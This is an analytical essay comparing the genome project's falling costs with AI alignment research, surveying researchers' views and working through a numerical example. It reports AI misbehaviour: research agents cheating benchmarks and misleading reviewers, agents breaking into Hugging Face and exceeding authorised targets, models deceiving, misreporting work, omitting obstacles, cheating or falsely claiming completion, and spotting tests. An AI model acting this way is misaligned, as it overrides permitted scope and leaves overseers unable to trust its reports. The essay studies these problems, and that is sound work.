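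Petri also shows that auditing is now partly automatic, since Sonnet 5 could test more than 50 solutions in those 60 hours. No public figures seem to compare the cost of an audit before and after such tools, or to track the cost of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Total spending on oversight may well be rising. OpenAI now monitors all the work its newest models do with software tools for outside customers, and says this has a "significant compute cost".

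Automated research needs oversight too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others it had imitated the benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. They reported none of the 39 as winners. To detect cheating, they relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts there, but Anthropic warns that future models might not. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

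### The model that OpenAI shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its target 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

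On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and how it reported its work.

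OpenAI had made its models less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jain said that a more persistent model is more useful but also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier release (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The replacement therefore seems to have returned OpenAI roughly to where it was in September, though the model's reports on its work are still somewhat less honest.

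### No cost per letter

The genome project could calculate how much work remained by subtracting the DNA letters it had sequenced from the total. A lower price per letter therefore reduced the remaining cost by a known amount. Alignment researchers cannot make this calculation because they have no agreed unit of progress and no total.

The share of a safety gap that a method closes depends on the benchmark, so it is not a fixed unit. A perfect score means only that the model passed every question in that set. Two tests of the same general fault can also give opposite results. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's evaluation, yet the UK government's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results may be correct, but there is no common scale for comparing them.

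Progress in alignment can also reverse. A finished stretch of DNA stayed finished, but training that reduces one fault in a model can worsen another. Chen and colleagues therefore had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. They did not test whether the improvements survive later training for other purposes. Old benchmarks also become too easy for more capable models, so researchers have to write new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good score less informative.

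Some failures have no test because they are new or so rare that nobody has built one. Others may appear only when a model works alone for days. The agents in the August study could try 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. If each trial took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to run 150 trials. Chen and colleagues expect that progress on such failures may be slower than progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

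*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with research that nobody can easily check. Automated alignment research could fail because the agents sabotage it or because nobody finds a solution, but the paper concentrates on a third possibility, that the results look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, so developers wrongly believe they have succeeded. A genome centre could send a finished clone to another laboratory and count the discrepancies, but there is no equivalent check on a prediction that a more capable future model will behave as well as its predecessors did in tests.

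For these reasons, the falling cost of fixing known failures does not show how much of the whole problem has become cheaper. If such fixes make up nine-tenths of the total cost, making them free would cut that total to a tenth. If they make up one-tenth, it would save only 10 percent. Nobody has a sound basis for choosing between these two shares.

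## Whether estimates of alignment difficulty should allow for a similar fall

Nobody can calculate how much work alignment still needs, but people have to guess, because the guess affects how much they spend and whether they think AI development should slow down. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside neural networks, drew a scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, the P versus NP problem, and impossible. People can assign probabilities to several marks instead of choosing one.

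The three problems differ in kind as well as difficulty. Inventors improved steam engines by trial and error for well over a century, during which boilers kept exploding. Apollo took a huge budget and hundreds of thousands of workers, but its engineers knew most of the physics before they started. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians have worked on it since 1971 and still don't know what sort of proof would settle it.

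A method that made each hour of work ten times as productive would shorten a project like Apollo, but it would do little for a problem like P versus NP unless it also supplied the missing idea. The genome project involved both kinds of work. Sequencing the gene-containing part of the genome took money and steadily better machines, but the laboratories of 2003 could not have sequenced a centromere even with unlimited money.

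Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods for weaknesses. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses Olah's scale to explain why he is still worried. He writes that alignment would be trivial, or about as hard as the steam engine, if developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect. The ten faults that Anthropic's agents reduced in 2026 were easy to detect. But Hubinger thinks it is still very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program. He doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP, but he doesn't rule that out.

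Hubinger argues that the difficult versions of the problem have not arrived yet. People can still check what a model did by reading the record of its actions, and the misalignment found so far has mostly been visible in models' written reasoning. He expects this to change as developers train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because those tasks reward gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this kind of training would be catastrophic at 20 to 25 percent.

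He has lowered one of his other estimates. In 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce a dangerous model by itself. He cut the figure to between 1 and 5 percent after models grew much larger without this happening. That is evidence about the particular danger he was estimating, which makes it a better reason to lower the estimate than the history of another field.

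Nobody seems to have published an argument about the difficulty of alignment based on the genome project, so the comparison here is untested. The people whose arguments follow had other examples in mind.

### Reasons to expect a fall

In a young field, researchers have tried only a few of the possible methods and may have missed a simple one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, is one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, but he gives a good example. Most neural networks once used sigmoids, smooth S-shaped functions that pass the training signal badly through many layers. The ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, is much simpler and works much better, but the field took decades to discover it and adopt it widely.

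Yudkowsky also expects alignment to have simple solutions of this kind. He says he does not consider the problem impossible for human scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries. He worries that researchers will have to make do with the equivalent of sigmoids when it counts. He agrees with the optimists that much better methods probably exist, but disagrees about whether anyone will find them in time.

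Some optimists point to how quickly the methods have changed. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". When he first explained his optimism in 2022, he did not know how the technology would develop. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earns a reward. Some theories predicted that this would produce deceptive models, and several early models were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o1 frequently deceived people in evaluations.

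Leike wrote this in January, eight months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception. His employer also sells models that he helps to align. He may still be right, but one bad model can interrupt the trend he describes, which makes it less reliable than the fall in DNA sequencing costs.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the research funder Open Philanthropy, gave more specific grounds for hope in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes, 2022). Researchers might learn to read an AI system's aims from its internal workings. They might build systems with deliberate limits, such as an inability to plan far ahead, that could still do useful research. Or they might have AI systems check one another. He thought researchers would probably learn to read aims in a basic way if powerful AI were several decades away, and gave even odds if it were less than one decade away.

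The largest reduction in difficulty would come from AI systems that do the research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he says this was "the wrong question" and asks instead how hard it would be to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. People and such AIs could then work on superintelligence together.

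Anyone able to build a safe superintelligence could also build a safe AI of merely expert ability, so building the expert AI first to help with alignment research never rules out a solution that was otherwise possible. It may also make a solution possible if people are not clever enough to find one alone. Even if they are, Carlsmith expects this approach to be quicker, because AIs would work faster than human researchers and in greater numbers. This argument shows only that the research AI is no harder to build than the superintelligence. Carlsmith judges that it is much easier, but accepts that others may dispute this.

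He is most hopeful about experiments on AI models. These run at computer speed, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, and their experiments often need less computing power than work on making models more capable. A year later, Anthropic's results with agents supported his view for faults that researchers know how to measure.

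People would still have to judge the work. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in 2023 that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. This was true of DNA sequencing. If it is also true of alignment, AI systems could propose thousands of ideas and people could pick out the good ones.

### Reasons to doubt it

Much of the disagreement is about whether Leike's claim holds for all alignment research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some research can be checked with a measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In sciences like biology, people have to interpret the results, but they keep correcting their interpretations with further experiments. In philosophy, or in predictions about the distant future, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith calls this last kind conceptual research, and he believes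 that people have a poor record of judging it.

Some alignment research is conceptual by this definition, such as working out how a future AI might deceive its overseers, or deciding whether a set of test results justifies calling a system safe. Experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. An AI trained to satisfy them could learn to repeat their mistakes.

Carlsmith is nevertheless cautiously optimistic. He suspects that building the research AI will mostly take experiments, and that automated experiments can then test ways of judging conceptual work. For example, two AIs might argue for opposite answers while researchers measure how often a human judge picks the right one. If he is wrong, conceptual research could delay everything else, as physical mapping sometimes delayed sequencing.

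Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they discuss combining many pieces of evidence into one judgement about safety. For example, ten research papers might each suggest that a new AI is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The papers look convincing together, but they may all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

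Suppose each of ten papers has a 20 percent chance of missing a scheming AI. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 to the power 10, or about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same theory, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and all ten miss the AI if the theory is wrong, that chance is at least one in ten. Adding more papers that rely on the theory would not bring it below one in ten.

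Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and therefore the same blind spots. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test's file name, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Current models also sometimes misreport their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time.

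Even a test that is run perfectly can give misleading results. Karnofsky compares a deceptive AI to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean because he was good at hiding his drug use. An AI that behaves well while people control it may also stop behaving well once it has power over them. And experiments on weaker systems may be a poor guide to stronger ones, much as a drug that works in mice can fail in people.

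The genome project's target also stayed fixed, whereas the alignment problem may grow as AI systems improve, so faster methods would have more work to do. According to Bowkis and colleagues, more capable systems produce work that is harder for people to check, and they have more ways to misbehave. Hubinger adds that misaligned models may change in character. Present models sometimes behave like the villainous AIs in fiction, which makes them easy to spot, but a more capable model might imitate what it thinks a real superintelligence would do, including hiding its intentions well.

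The genome laboratories could also publish a draft and correct it later. Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that this will not be possible in alignment. He compares testing an AI in a laboratory to making a man mock dictator of a town before giving him a country. The man may behave well because the townspeople can still throw him out, and nobody, including him, learns what he would do with an army until he has one. Theories about complicated systems often fail the first time people use them in new conditions, and Soares thinks that with a very powerful AI there might be no chance to correct the failure.

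Carlsmith replies that people often predict behaviour they have never tested. For example, he can be confident that a friend wouldn't stab him, even if he has never handed the friend a knife. This is a fair answer to the claim that we can never learn about untested situations from experiments. But his confidence also rests on what he knows about people in general, many of whom have held knives, and no one has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than humans.

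The comparison with the steam engine can also mislead here. Engineers made steam engines safe by studying the ones that exploded. If one bad alignment failure is final, researchers can't learn from it in the same way, so even a problem that would take a modest amount of work could end in disaster.

Soares also argues that alignment will always lag behind capabilities, partly because alignment research speeds up capabilities too. He thinks someone who learns how a model works will see how to make it more efficient, probably before they see how to correct its aims. He also expects that AI systems able to help with alignment will already have been able to help with capabilities for some time.

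Carlsmith starts from the same overlap and finds it somewhat reassuring. Companies want their AI systems to do good work in biology, business and software, so they have a strong commercial reason to learn how to check work that is hard to check. Some of what they learn should carry over to alignment. He adds that the solution may come too late, or only from systems powerful enough to be dangerous. Both he and Soares could be right, because the same discovery can make alignment research more productive and leave less time for it.

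The youth of alignment research may not be much of an advantage either. Carlsmith points out that AI systems need experts and examples of excellent work to learn a job, and a young field has few of either. The genome project could draw on an older field, since biologists had been using Sanger sequencing for 13 years when it began.

### Counting better methods twice

Expecting a large fall in the cost of alignment is not enough reason to lower an estimate of its difficulty, because the estimate may already include the fall. The two $3 billion figures of 1988 differed in this way. The price of sequencing one genome, at a dollar a letter, was calculated with no improvement in methods, while the budget for the whole programme relied on a 25-fold rise in productivity.

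Suppose a forecaster in 1988 had correctly expected methods to become about 25 times as productive. Dividing the price of a human sequence by 25 would have given a sensible forecast of $120 million, since a sequence would have cost less than $257 million at the price reported in November 2002. Dividing the programme's budget by 25 would also have given $120 million, but the programme cost the United States at least $2.7 billion. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than 20, even though the forecaster was right about the technology.

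The right factor by which to reduce an estimate is the expected improvement divided by the improvement the estimate already assumes. A forecaster in 1988 who expected a 50-fold rise in productivity could have halved the plan's cost estimate for sequencing. But prices fell no further than the plan assumed, so no reduction was justified.

This is hard to apply to alignment because few people state what their estimates assume. Carlsmith's old question was about people working without AI help, so an answer to it could be reduced to allow for that help. His new question already includes some AI help, which should not be subtracted again. Hubinger strongly supports using AI systems for alignment research, so his view that the problem could be as big as Apollo presumably allows for some of their help. Someone who lowers that estimate to the steam engine because they expect AI to cut the work tenfold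 may be counting the same help twice.

Olah's scale has no place to record these assumptions. Each person could make two marks, one assuming people work with present methods and one assuming all the help they expect. The distance between the marks would show how much improvement they had already counted.

Probabilities can rest on the same unstated assumption. A careful person who gives alignment a 30 percent chance of success has already accounted for the cases in which a better method turns up. When one does turn up, the estimate should change only to the extent that this was unexpected. For example, someone who was nearly certain that AI agents would be running alignment experiments by 2026 had little reason to become more optimistic when they did.

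Pessimists can make a matching mistake. If they shorten their estimate of the time left because AI will speed up capabilities research, they should also consider how much it will speed up alignment research.

### A worked example

A calculation shows how much the outcome depends on when a new method arrives and which work it doesn't speed up. The inputs are invented, so the results are not evidence about the real chance of solving alignment. Suppose the problem needs 100 units of work, researchers complete 5 units a year with present methods, and they have 8 years before somebody builds an AI for which the work must be ready. At that rate, they would finish 40 of the 100 units.

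Now suppose that a new method arrives after *t* years and makes the work ten times as fast, or 50 units a year. By the deadline the researchers will have completed 5*t* + 50(8 − *t*) = 400 − 45*t* units. This is at least 100 if *t* is no more than 300 ÷ 45, or about 6.7 years. If the method has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each year, the researchers' chance of finishing is 1 − 0.9^6.7, or about 50 percent.

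Some of the work, such as having people check the finished system, might not be sped up by the method and might have to wait until the rest is done. If this work makes up 30 of the 100 units, it takes 6 years at 5 units a year, which leaves 2 years for the other 70 units. If the method arrives after *t* years, the researchers complete 5*t* + 50(2 − *t*) units in those 2 years, or 100 − 45*t*. This is at least 70 only if *t* is at most 30 ÷ 45, or about 0.7 years. The chance that the method arrives by then is 1 − 0.9 to the power 0.7, or about 7 percent.

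A more powerful method would not help much, because even one that completed the 70 units instantly would have to arrive within 2 years, and the chance of that is 19 percent.

The order of the work matters far more. If the researchers can do the 30 slow units first, by hand, while they wait for the method, they finish these after 6 years and move on to the rest. The method can again arrive as late as year 6.7, and the chance of success returns to 50 percent with the same amount of slow work.

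This supports Hubinger's view that people should work on the hard parts of alignment now and not leave them to future AI researchers. He warns that there may be no time to do everything at the end, particularly if companies are racing each other. He recommends building model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. He wants to use them next to investigate the dangers of training models for long tasks. But if the slow work is checking a system that nobody has built yet, there may be no way to start early.

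The new method might also bring the deadline closer, as Soares fears. If its arrival halves the remaining time, the researchers complete 5*t* + 25(8 − *t*) units, and the method has to arrive by year 5. If it speeds up capabilities research as much as alignment research and so cuts the remaining time to a tenth, they complete 40 units no matter when it arrives, the same as without it.

| Assumption | Latest useful arrival of the tenfold method | Chance at 10 percent a year |
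|---|---|---|
| The method speeds up all 100 units | year 6.7 | 50 percent |
| 30 units stay slow and must come last | year 0.7 | 7 percent |
| 30 units stay slow, but people do them first | year 6.7 | 50 percent |
| The method speeds up everything but halves the time left | year 5 | 41 percent |
| The method speeds up everything but cuts the time left to a tenth | never | none |
| The figure of 100 units already assumed the method | never | none |

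The last row shows the double count. If the estimate of 100 units already assumed the tenfold method was in use, the same work would be 1,000 units measured by present methods, which complete 5 a year. Even if the tenfold method arrived tomorrow, the researchers could complete at most 400 of those units in 8 years. Someone who counted the speedup twice would put the chance of success at 50 percent instead of zero.

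The results also depend on the figure of 10 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, the chance in the first row falls to 29 percent and the chance in the second to about 3 percent. At 20 percent, they rise to 77 and 14 percent. Work that must wait until the end therefore lowers the chance by more than either of these changes in the yearly figure shifts it.

An optimist could object that the new method already exists, since AI agents can now search for ways to reduce known faults. If a method ten times as fast were available today and the deadline stayed the same, the researchers would finish in time as long as the slow work made up no more than a third of the total. With 33 slow units out of 100, the slow work takes 6.6 years and the rest takes 1.3, which just fits into 8 years. With 40 slow units, the total is 9.2 years.
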